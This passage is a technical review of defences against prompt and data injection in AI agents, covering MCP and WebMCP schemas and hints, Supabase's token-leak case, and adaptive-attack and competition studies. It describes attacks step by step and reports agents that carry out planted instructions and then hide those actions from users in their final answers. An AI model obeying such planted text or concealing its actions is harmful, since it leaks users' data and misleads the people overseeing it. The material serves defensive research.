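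The differences between models on web pages may mean less than they seem to. The published percentages are consistent with only 15 web-page attacks per model, in which case the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by four attacks. The JSON rates appear to be based on about 67 attacks per model and fall in a fairly narrow range, so they are better evidence that all six models had the weakness than they are for any ranking.

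### Defences built for planted instructions

Choi and colleagues then tested agents running GPT-5.2 in a modified version of AgentDojo. Its tools returned JSON instead of YAML, and the researchers added 108 data injection attacks to 935 existing instruction injection attacks. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2 per cent of attempts against the agent with no added defence, and in at most 0.7 per cent with any of the defences. The table gives the results for data injection.

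| Defence | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first and has separate agents carry it out | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
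| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the planner | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal tracking | Also checks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard detected 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks, which contained nothing that looked like an order. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and an agent that applies a "maintainer's" fix appears to be doing what the user wanted. It let 94 of the data attacks through and referred the other 14 to a person. In 13 of those 14 cases, it gave a reason unrelated to the false data, which would have misled the person.

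The gap between 0.7 and 50 per cent probably overstates how much safer agents are from planted instructions than from planted data. The instruction attacks came from a public benchmark and were probably familiar to the model, whereas the researchers wrote the data attacks for this study, knowing the format the agent used. The comparison still shows that an agent's resistance to the older instruction attacks is weak evidence that it will resist data injection.

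### Unpredictable field names

The easiest defence that helped was making the structure hard to forge. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the shopping attack because it gives each item on a page a random identifier. The vulnerable web agents numbered the items in order, so an attacker could predict a particular button's number.

Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to JSON by adding six random characters to every field name. If each character is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are about 2.2 billion possible suffixes. The attacker writes the hostile text before the software generates the suffix, and so has almost no chance of guessing it. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 41.8 to 3.0 per cent, while the model's accuracy without attacks hardly changed, from 84.8 to 83.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell more, from 81.2 to 74.1 per cent.

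The defence works differently in the two formats. On a web page, code looks up the identifier before it clicks anything, and in the tests no attack with a missing or wrong identifier succeeded. When the researchers gave the attacker the correct identifier, the success rate rose to between 60 and 100 per cent, so the protection depends on keeping the identifier secret. For JSON, the software adds an instruction to the prompt to trust only fields with the right suffix. This instruction is advisory, so a model that overlooks the suffix can still use a false field.

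This explains part of the weaker result in AgentDojo, where random names reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1 to 28.7 per cent. Many of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. When the user asked for the total of all transactions, for example, the agent included an invented transaction even though its field names had the wrong suffix. A program that counted or added only the genuine records would not have made this mistake. Random names are still worth using, since the agent completed 83.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks with them and 86.5 per cent without. They only work in formats that have named fields or identifiers, so they cannot protect a plain document.

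### Stripping punctuation

A developer can also remove any characters that might be mistaken for structure from untrusted fields. With JSON, this reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 to 3.0 per cent, the same as random field names did, but it also reduced the model's accuracy without attacks from 84.8 to 67.9 per cent.

The loss occurs because the software has to remove many different characters, any of which a model may treat as structure. The same characters appear in web addresses and file paths, which an agent often needs exactly as written. A support agent might receive a bug report in which the path to the faulty file no longer works because some of its characters were removed.

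Stripping punctuation worked less well for web pages. It cut accuracy to between 67.2 and 80.6 per cent across the six models, and attacks still succeeded up to 26.7 per cent of the time. Ordinary software rarely faces this trade-off between accuracy and security, because one program can mark punctuation as harmless and a parser can still recover the original text. With a model, the developer has to remove the punctuation to be reasonably sure that it has no effect.

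### Tracking where values came from

CaMeL's strict mode was the only defence to stop every data injection attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent. Choi and colleagues conclude that this kind of tracking works if the software labels data correctly and the policies are detailed enough.

Neither condition is easy to meet. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1 per cent of attacks succeed because of a programming error. When the quarantined reader extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost the label that marked it as untrusted, so later checks accepted it. The researchers reported the error to CaMeL's developers, and normal mode may do better once they correct it.

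The policies need to be detailed. Progent kept utility at 81.4 per cent but blocked an attack only when a rule limited the value that the attacker had changed. For example, a rule that lets an agent pay suppliers does not stop it from paying the wrong one. To catch that, code has to compare the account number with the one in the company's records, and someone has to write a similar rule for every kind of action that matters.

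### Keeping typed fields apart in code

These results show that a typed field offers only a limited guarantee. A customer cannot put a sentence in a ticket's status field, but the model usually receives the status and the body in the same block of text. If the body contains text that looks like a status field, the model may report the status the customer wrote, even though the database still holds the correct one.

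A count of bits has the same problem. The status carries 2 bits if code extracts it and gives the planner nothing else from the ticket. If the planner reads the whole ticket, the customer can use the entire body to influence what the planner takes the status to be.

Developers can avoid this by having code read the typed fields. Suppose a company pays refunds only after a manager approves them. An agent that decides from the ticket's comments whether a manager has agreed is exposed to data injection. Code can instead look up the approval in the database and check which account recorded it. The body of the ticket then has no effect on the answer, because the parser and the database keep it separate from the approver's name.

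A quarantined reader alone does not provide this separation. A quarter of the attacks on CaMeL without policies succeeded because its quarantined reader extracted false values from records that mixed trusted and untrusted fields. It would be safer for code to pass the reader one untrusted field at a time and supply the trusted fields directly. The Berkeley shopping agent did something close to this by having its reader score each review separately, so a review that imitated five others would still produce only one pair of scores.

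Nikolić and colleagues replace untrusted text on web pages with placeholders, which should also prevent this misreading. The agent can still see the real buttons, but it never reads a review that might imitate one.

Telling the model which sources to trust is much less effective than removing the untrusted text. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) compares the two approaches for WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer tools to agents in a browser. Trust labels made almost no difference to attacks hidden in tool results, because the software assigned each label when the site registered the tool, before the tool had returned anything to judge. Replacing the returned content with placeholders stopped almost all of these attacks. But the agent could still see each tool's name, and it sometimes called a hostile tool because the name suited the task.

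## Output schemas and hints in MCP and WebMCP

Code can separate typed fields from a stranger's text only if the developer knows which fields a tool will return and what each can hold. MCP gives toolmakers a standard way to declare this. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent's application calls them. For example, a company might run a server for its ticket system, and the support worker's AI assistant would contain the client.

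Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, part of the specification of 28 July 2026, defines two places for data in a tool result. The unstructured content is a list of items, usually text, and the structured content is JSON that ordinary software can read field by field. A server may declare an output schema for the structured content. It must then return results that conform to the schema, but the client only "should" check them, so a client that never checks can still comply with the specification.

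When a client checks results against the output schema, it mainly catches a server's mistakes. The check offers little protection against a dishonest server, which writes its own schema and can make it very permissive. An honest server's schema protects the agent from third parties only if it restricts the fields they can write in.

### Closing the weather tool's vocabulary

One of the specification's examples is a weather tool with three required fields. Temperature and humidity are numbers, and "conditions" is a string. In the sample response, "conditions" is "Partly cloudy", but a page of instructions would also conform to the schema. Few strangers can write to a weather service's feed, but a ticket system could use the same string type for ticket titles written by customers.

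This version of the schema restricts all three fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "temperature": { "type": "integer", "minimum": -90, "maximum": 60 },
    "conditions": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["clear", "partly cloudy", "cloudy", "fog",
               "rain", "snow", "storm", "other"]
    },
    "humidity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 }
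  },
  "required": ["temperature", "conditions", "humidity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" list contains the only permitted conditions. The numbers, which had no limits in the original, now have a minimum and a maximum, and the tool rounds them to whole numbers. The last setting forbids undeclared fields, which JSON Schema allows by default. In the original, a server could add a field called "note", fill it with text and still pass the check.

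The new schema allows 151 × 8 × 101, or 122,008, different results, so its capacity is about 17 bits, while the original schema's capacity has no upper limit. The new schema loses some detail, since a forecast of volcanic ash becomes "other".

The July revision lets developers write schemas stricter or looser than this one. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), an output schema can now use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, and a structured result can be any JSON value. A tool could return a single boolean or an unrestricted string, and both would count as structured.

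Apple's programming software Xcode provides an example of a loose schema. A developer reported in *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`* that Xcode's tool for listing open windows declares one field, a string called "message", and that the server left out the structured result.

### The unchecked text copy

The schema covers only the structured part of a result. A server that returns structured content should also repeat it as text, for compatibility with older clients. In the specification's example of a tool that lists users, the structured part is a list of records, while the text is an English sentence containing the same names and email addresses. A client could check the records and then give the model the unchecked sentence.

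Clients differ in which version they pass on. Ola Hungerford, an MCP maintainer, examined the code of 18 open-source projects for *Structured Content vs Content* (2026). She counted one twice because its Python and .NET implementations behave differently.

| What the model receives when a result has both parts | Clients |
|---|---|
| Text only | 10 |
| Structured content only | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

Cline and Google's Gemini CLI are among the clients that send only text. OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code prefer the structured version. Hungerford left out closed-source products, but a user of the code editor Cursor tested three other clients in August 2026 and reported the results in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*. Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps all preferred structured content, while Cursor dropped it whenever the text part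 was empty.

Most servers do not send structured content. In a companion survey of 22 popular servers, Hungerford found that 19 sent only text. GitHub's server sends JSON as text, with no schema. Supabase's developers wrote schemas for their database tools, but a software library removes the schemas before they reach a client.

A developer who restricts a field therefore has to restrict the text copy too. Suppose the weather server returns "rain" from its fixed list but adds a forecaster's remarks to the text. Fifteen of Hungerford's 19 clients would pass those remarks to the model. The other four would send only the structured content, but they too turn it into text, and the model can misread structured data.

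The specification also requires servers to "sanitize" their output, and *Tools* gives no method for this. A server can easily remove characters that would break a web page, but a polite request in English for other customers' records contains no such characters.

### Error messages as guidance

When a tool runs but cannot complete a request, an MCP server reports the problem in an ordinary tool result with an error flag. Clients should pass this report to the model so that it can correct the request and retry. In the specification's example, the error message states that the departure date must be in the future and gives the current date.

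An error message of this kind is meant to change what the model does next, and a model that ignored all such guidance would be worse at its job. This makes the message an attractive place for hostile text. Like the error message in a ticket, it may include a stranger's input, and a carelessly written server might also forward an error from another company's system.

The specification's example contains only text. A server could instead choose an error code from a fixed list, such as "date in the past", and build the message from the code and its own clock. The model would still learn how to correct the request, without seeing anything a stranger wrote.

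### Four hints and their defaults

Output schemas describe what tools return. MCP also has annotations, which describe how tools behave. Since March 2025, a server has been able to use them to attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) is the maintainers' main account of annotations.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
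|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite data, rather than only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

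The defaults are the most cautious values, so a client that follows them treats a tool without annotations as able to delete things, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world.

When developers first discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said trustworthy hints would be very useful but wondered how a client could use hints it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the final specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide which servers to trust and how much weight to give their hints.

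The defaults largely support Hosmer. They are already as cautious as possible, so a server can only loosen them, for example by declaring a tool read-only. An untrusted server's hints are therefore useless to a client that follows the defaults strictly. They may still help a laxer client, such as one that shows a warning only when a server declares a tool destructive. Hungerford and colleagues say that many servers omit annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

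### Hints and contracts

According to Hungerford and colleagues, clients mostly use hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a trusted search tool immediately but list the files a deletion tool is about to remove. Clients could also use hints to help people choose tools, but so far none lets users filter tools by annotation or shows annotations in an approval request. The closest equivalent in use is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17 per cent of its users have turned on.

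Code can also enforce rules based on hints. For example, a client could block all open-world tools once an agent has read private data. This would break up the lethal trifecta, which depends on the combination of tools in a session, so no single tool's hints can reveal it. Hungerford and colleagues mention a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

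Such a rule is only as reliable as the hints it uses, and even an honest developer can set one incorrectly. For example, customers write most of the text in a company's ticket database, but the developer of a tool that reads it might set openWorldHint to false because the tool appears to work in a closed domain. It is safer to interpret the hint as describing where the text originally came from.

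Hungerford and colleagues state that annotations neither help a model resist prompt injection nor enforce anything. They distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they want access controls or the software that runs the tool to serve its purpose instead.

In a ticket system, for example, a server can set readOnlyHint on a search tool to indicate that the tool will not change any tickets. If a programmer later makes the tool close old tickets as well but forgets to update the hint, the client will run it without asking the user. A contract could be a database account without write permission, so that the attempt to close tickets would fail regardless of the hint.

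Developers disagree about how much they need hints. Hungerford and colleagues report that people building autonomous agents regard confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes (restricted environments for running software), while companies adopting MCP want more annotations. The companies have a practical reason to want them, since a sandbox cannot detect whether an email contains confidential information.

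### Proposed trust labels for results

The four hints are part of the tool's definition, so they stay the same whatever a call returns. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed labels for individual results in SEP-1913. Morrow's November 2025 summary, in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, content from the open world and signs of malicious activity, along with a record of where data came from. If a search returns a mixture, a server could label each item separately.

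The client would carry these labels through the session. According to a Model Context Protocol post of 13 March 2026, the session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a true-or-false label would stay on once any result had set it. If an agent read a customer's ticket and then looked up another customer's account, the client would mark the session as containing both outside text and private data, and could require approval for any email the agent tried to send afterwards.

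FIDES labels the planner's context in much the same way, and SEP-1913 would probably have a similar drawback. Labels would accumulate over a long session until most useful actions required approval. Labelling each item would also give a ticket's status and body the same label, unless the server returned them as separate items.

MCP has not adopted the proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether the protocol should have labels on results at all. The charter's group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The July specification allows annotations on a result's content, but they cover only its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. A server can therefore use them to mark text as intended for the user, but not as written by a stranger.

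Another draft in the charter, SEP-1862, would let a client request hints from the server about a particular call before making it. Currently, a tool that can both read and delete files has to be marked as destructive, even when an agent is only reading. Hints specific to each call would spare users some unnecessary confirmations, but the client would still have to trust the server.

### Hints on websites

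The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* brings tools of this kind to ordinary websites. Each tool is a function on the page with a written description and a schema. A shop could offer one function for searching its products and another for placing an order, so the agent would not have to find the right buttons. The agent usually acts inside the user's logged-in session, so it can reach whatever the user's account can.

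WebMCP is unfinished. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, describes it as a draft that is not on the path to becoming a web standard, although Chrome offers it in a public trial and ChatGPT's built-in browser supports it. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) recorded that, as of 20 August 2026, architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not formally responded, and a description of the main threats was still in draft.

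Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for people who build websites, recommends three hints:

- untrustedContentHint, for tools that return users' writing or data from outside the site;
- consequentialHint, for important or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money;
- readOnlyHint, for tools that change nothing.

WebMCP's untrusted-content hint has no exact equivalent among MCP's four hints. It is more direct than openWorldHint because it describes what a tool returns rather than what the tool connects to. But a site sets the hint for the whole tool at registration, so a ticket's system-written status gets the same warning as its body. The trust labels that had little effect in *WebMCP-Phalanx* shared this limitation.

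A site's developer can also forget the hint, and a malicious site can leave it out. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, avoids this problem in its developer tools documentation by describing the output of any WebMCP tool as untrusted and telling client programs to treat it as potentially malicious input.

The hint for consequential actions was harder to define. At W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) on 14 May, Johann Hofmann favoured a hint about whether an action is reversible. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but he was unsure how to classify a calendar entry that invites other people. Dominic Farolino suggested that the tool's written description could explain such details to the agent. Hofmann objected that the hint was meant for software that might hide certain tools or ask for confirmation, not for the model, which the group wanted to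 trust less. Victor Huang pointed out that code can reliably filter tools by a boolean or a value from a fixed set.

The main advantage of a typed hint, identified in Hofmann's objection, is that code can act on it without asking a model to interpret a sentence, so hostile text elsewhere in the session cannot change the outcome. At that meeting, the group agreed only to identify use cases. Chrome's documentation has since added the consequential-action hint.

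### Chrome's limits and guardrails

Chrome recommends that a single tool output stay below 1,500 characters, a tool's description below 500, a parameter's description below 150, and each name below 30. Chrome says these limits are meant to avoid triggering agents' own safeguards. A shorter output gives an attacker less room, but 1,500 characters is more than seven times the length of the issue title that Khan used to make Cline's agent run a command.

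In guidance for people who build agents, Chrome for Developers divides safeguards into deterministic ones, which give the same result every time, and probabilistic ones, which depend on a model.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Code rejects a tool result that is too long | The limit the developer sets |
| Restricted origins | The agent can deal only with websites relevant to the task | A correct list of sites |
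| Confirmation | The user approves an action | The user's attention, and knowing when to ask |
| Spotlighting | The application marks or encodes untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data | The model's obedience |
| Classifier | A program looks for injected instructions and replaces a suspicious result with an error | Recognising the attack |
| Critic | A second model compares a proposed call with the user's request | The second model's judgement |

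Restricting origins is probably the most dependable of these against theft, for the same reason that Salesforce's list of permitted destinations was. But the site where the agent found the hostile text is usually relevant to the task, so the agent can still act there. For example, a stranger's product review could lead it to buy something from the same shop.

The guidance lists telling the model about the untrusted-content hint as a deterministic safeguard, but gives the details of that advice with spotlighting, among the probabilistic ones. It belongs in the probabilistic group because, although code can reliably add the warning to the prompt, the model may not follow it.

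Under the advice on confirmation, agent builders should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise. This default is cautious, but a malicious site could get around it by declaring its order function read-only. MCP's rule against trusting hints from untrusted servers would prevent that. An agent that constantly visits unfamiliar websites can trust few servers, so it should probably ask the user before any call that might spend money or reveal private data, whatever the site declares.

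### Arcjet's separation of guidance and evidence

Some tools return advice as well as data, and developers want agents to act on the advice. Arcjet, which sells security software for web applications, describes its approach in *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*. Its product blocks suspicious web requests, and its MCP server lets customers' agents investigate the blocked requests.

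A blocked request can still carry an attacker's text to an AI agent. For example, someone sends a website a request with hostile text in its URL, and Arcjet blocks it. If a developer later asks an agent why the request failed, and the tool's explanation quotes the URL, the agent reads the attacker's text in a sentence that appears to come from Arcjet.

Arcjet therefore keeps untrusted text out of any field that contains guidance. Its server builds the summary, reason and suggested actions only from fixed choices, counts, thresholds, policy decisions and prewritten templates. A summary might state that prompt injection detection denied the request. The server puts the address and other evidence in a separate part of the result called "untrustedData", and descriptions in the output schema label them as attacker-written and for display only.

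Arcjet's published schema includes one field limited to "ALLOW", "DENY" or "ERROR". It declares the summary, reason and suggested actions as plain strings, so a client that checks output against the schema would accept any text in them. The protection comes from the code that writes these strings, which Arcjet tests by putting hostile text into addresses, rule names, error details and other inputs and checking that none of it appears in the trusted fields.

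These tests can show that Arcjet's own sentences contain no untrusted text, but not that an agent will ignore the untrusted evidence beside them. The model still receives both parts, and Arcjet acknowledges that labelling the evidence does not make it "magically safe". The company reports no attack success rates. An agent that needs only the conclusion would be safer if code removed the evidence before the model saw the result and displayed it only to the developer.

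### A refund tool that advises the agent

Suppose the support agent tries to refund the customer who opened ticket 4127, and the refund fails. The payment company's error message quotes the account holder's name, which the customer typed. If the refund tool passes that message to the agent, the customer can write an instruction in the name field, and the agent will receive it as an explanation of what to do next.

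The developer can instead make the tool return one of three values:

| What the tool's code finds | Advice |
|---|---|
| The payment company did not respond | "retry" |
| The company has already refunded the order | "stop" |
| The name on the account does not match the order | "ask the user" |

The advice carries log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, and the developer wrote all of it. The text copy must contain only the same value. If the server adds the payment company's message to help with debugging, most of the clients in Hungerford's survey will pass the customer's text to the model.

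The advice can still be wrong. If the payment company sent the money but failed to confirm it, "retry" leads to a second refund. The risk grows if the developer has a model read the error message and choose the value. Text in the name field could then cause that model to return "retry" instead of "stop", and the schema would accept it because "retry" is an allowed value.

The agent can also ignore correct advice. If the worker has told it to make sure the customer gets their money today, it might respond to "stop" by calling the refund tool again or issuing store credit. It might respond to "ask the user" with a question that leaves out the mismatched name. The output schema restricts what the tool returns and has no effect on the agent's next call.

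Ordinary code can prevent each of these errors from causing harm:

| Advice | What could go wrong | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|
| "retry" | The customer receives two refunds | Give the refund one reference number and reject a second payment under it |
| "stop" | The agent tries again or uses another tool | Block refunds and store credit for that order until a manager reopens it |
| "ask the user" | The agent pays without asking, or asks a misleading question | Hold the payment and show an approval request built from the order and payment records |

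The store-credit tool needs the same check as the refund tool, since either could compensate the customer twice. With these checks, an agent that ignores "stop" receives an error instead of issuing another refund. The advice is still useful because an agent that follows it makes fewer failed calls.

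## Warning the model about its data

Some tools have to return free text rather than values from a fixed list, and the easiest safeguard is to tell the model not to follow instructions in that text. In 2025, Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers, put such a warning around the results of its database tool. Around the same time, the security company General Analysis showed how a customer's support ticket could lead a developer's coding agent to expose a private table.

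### The ticket in the Supabase database

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's account. A company keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets, and Cursor fetches them through Supabase's MCP server. One message contains hostile text from a customer. After reading it, Cursor may query a private table of integration tokens, the credentials that connect the company's software to other services, and add the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read.

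Supabase offers row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each account may see. These rules would have kept the customer out of the tokens table, but the agent used an account called service_role, which the rules do not restrict. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, because the database still enforces the rules and the agent had higher privileges. That is accurate, but it did not help the company in the scenario, because the database checked what the developer's agent was allowed to do and could not detect that a customer had written the instruction.

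Willison describes the case as another lethal trifecta. Most such attacks require a user to combine several MCP servers, but here a single server met all three conditions.

As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

### Six safeguards for one database

Supabase already had some protections that code enforces, and it added others that depend on the model.

| Safeguard | Advisory or enforced | Effect on the hostile ticket |
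|---|---|---|
| Warning around each query result | Advisory | Makes the agent less likely to follow the ticket |
| Warning in the query tool's description | Advisory | The same |
| Read-only mode | Enforced | Stops the agent from adding the tokens to the ticket |
| Access to one project only | Enforced | Protects the company's other projects, but not a table in the same one |
| Switching off groups of tools | Enforced | Removes tools that the task doesn't need |
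| Approval of each tool call | Cursor enforces the pause, and the user makes the decision | Works if the user notices the query for tokens |

The second warning is in the tool's description, which PolicyLayer's *High-risk tools in Supabase* reproduces. The model therefore gets the same advice before it runs a query and when the results arrive. Supabase's documentation page *Model context protocol (MCP)* says the wrapping is "not foolproof".

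Read-only mode is a much stronger safeguard. According to the server's published instructions, Supabase runs the agent's queries through a database account that cannot write, and disables the other tools that make changes. If instructions in the ticket lead the agent to add a new message, the database rejects it. Supabase recommends this mode, and its dashboard can include the setting in the connection address, but without the setting, the server can write. Similarly, without the project setting, the agent can access every project in the account.

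Read-only mode also leaves the tokens readable. If the developer has connected another tool that can send email or fetch web pages, the agent can still send the tokens out through it. Willison saw enormous risk even in a read-only connection, and Supabase agrees that prompt injection remains the main concern in that mode.

A database account that could read the tickets table but not the tokens table would have stopped the attack, whatever other tools the agent had. In September 2025, Supabase listed permissions for particular tools and data among its planned improvements. In the meantime, its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. Supabase had at first disputed General Analysis's set-up but later accepted that many people who build software with AI work directly on the live database.

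In July 2025, gregnr, a Supabase engineer, argued about the wrapper with tptacek on Hacker News. The engineer wrote that it had significantly lowered the chance of a successful attack, even with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and relatively weak model, and that the published attacks had stopped working. The engineer added that such measures were only mitigations and that prompt injection remained unsolved.

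The critic compared the wrapper to cleaning up untrusted JavaScript before running it with full privileges, an approach that has repeatedly failed. The critic proposed what amounts to the dual-model pattern, but acknowledged that Cursor has only one model context, and Supabase does not control Cursor. A company that supplies a tool to other people's agents can restrict what the tool does and choose the text around its results, but it cannot redesign the agents.

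### Marked text, repeated requests and ranked sources

Supabase's wrapper belongs to a family of methods that try to keep the model's attention on the right instructions. In the support office, three of them would work as follows:

- With spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, the application marks or encodes the ticket's text, and the prompt explains that marked text is data.
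- With prompt sandwiching, the application repeats the worker's request after the ticket, so that the model reads it again before choosing an action.
- With instruction-hierarchy training, the model's developer produces many examples in which a low-ranked source, such as a tool result, conflicts with a higher-ranked one, such as the user. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source.

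Related methods, such as StruQ and Meta SecAlign, train a model to continue with the original task by showing it examples of injected text. Like the methods that change the prompt, they are advisory, but they change the model itself, so an application's developer gets the benefit without writing anything.

Early tests of these methods used attacks written without knowledge of the defence, and the results made the methods look close to a solution. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1 per cent against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign reported 2 per cent on the same benchmark.

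### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who could see how well each attempt worked and try again. Some of the attackers were programs that proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. Others were people, including more than 500 in an online competition.

Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. The other ten are meant to resist prompt injection.

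| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injected examples | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injected examples | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for injections | Above 90% |
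| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attacker could try many texts and discard the failures before finding one that worked, so these rates do not mean that a stranger's first ticket would succeed 95 per cent of the time. The attackers also received more feedback than a customer would. Against the scanners, for example, the search program received the scanner's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a well-resourced attacker, as is normal in computer security, because a defence that stops only weak attackers fails against stronger ones. They also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, since the tests differed.

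People were better at attacking these defences than the programs were. On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants together broke every scenario. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with a prompting defence and those that worked without one. The warning seems to have blocked familiar wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Successful attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign usually imitated a message from a higher-ranked source. Training a model to obey the highest-ranked source doesn't help if the model misidentifies the source of the text. Ye and colleagues measured this same confusion inside models.

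The Supabase engineer's evidence looks weaker in this light. The wrapper stopped published attacks, and spotlighting passed the same kind of test. Nobody in that discussion reported testing the wrapper against an attacker who had read its open-source code and written a ticket to get around it.

None of the twelve defences is a permission system like Supabase's read-only mode, which prevents the database account from writing no matter how many times an attacker revises a ticket.

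### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

A developer who reads "I also copied the integration tokens into ticket 4127" can at least revoke the tokens, but agents do not always report what they have done. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) divides successful attacks into overt ones, which the agent's final answer reveals, and covert ones, which it does not. The attack success rate is the sum of the overt and covert rates. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the agent mentions 8 of them, the overt rate is 8 per cent and the covert rate is 12 per cent.

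Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 runs in which earlier attacks had succeeded. In about 71 per cent of the overt cases, the agent stopped working after carrying out the attacker's action. In about 68 per cent of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task. They explain this by saying that such agents' answers mostly summarise the latest step, so an agent that finishes the user's task will probably describe only that task.

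The researchers then designed an attack to produce covert successes and tested it on four models, using 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Its covert success rate was 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack. It also had the highest covert success rate under each of five defences, including delimiters, a repeated user request and an instruction to ignore injected commands. This comparison between attacks does not show that the defences had no effect. GPT-4o judged whether each answer disclosed the attack, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of a second model and of people.

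The agent's answer is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. A ticket system could show, beside the answer, a list of every change the agent made. If ordinary code built the list from the system's own records, hostile text could not remove an entry. The list would have to be short, because users rarely read full logs of an agent's tool calls.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

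The company Gray Swan worked with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes to run the largest published test of hidden attacks. In this competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, all from 2025 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and participants filled a gap in one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or a product review. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of a marketing message meant to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, code checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether its final answer concealed the action.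 An attack normally had to pass both checks.

The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5 per cent. The rates were 4.82 per cent for agents using ordinary tools, 3.13 per cent for those operating a screen and 2.51 per cent for those writing code.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A customer filing a ticket would have to guess most of this. But participants had to succeed with a single message, and a real attacker may be able to send several that build on one another.

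For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and even the strongest models did not become harder to break as the competition went on.

The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other competition models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is, which is another reason to distrust low success rates on a fixed list of attacks.

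A model's training appears to matter more than its general ability. Scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to attacks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

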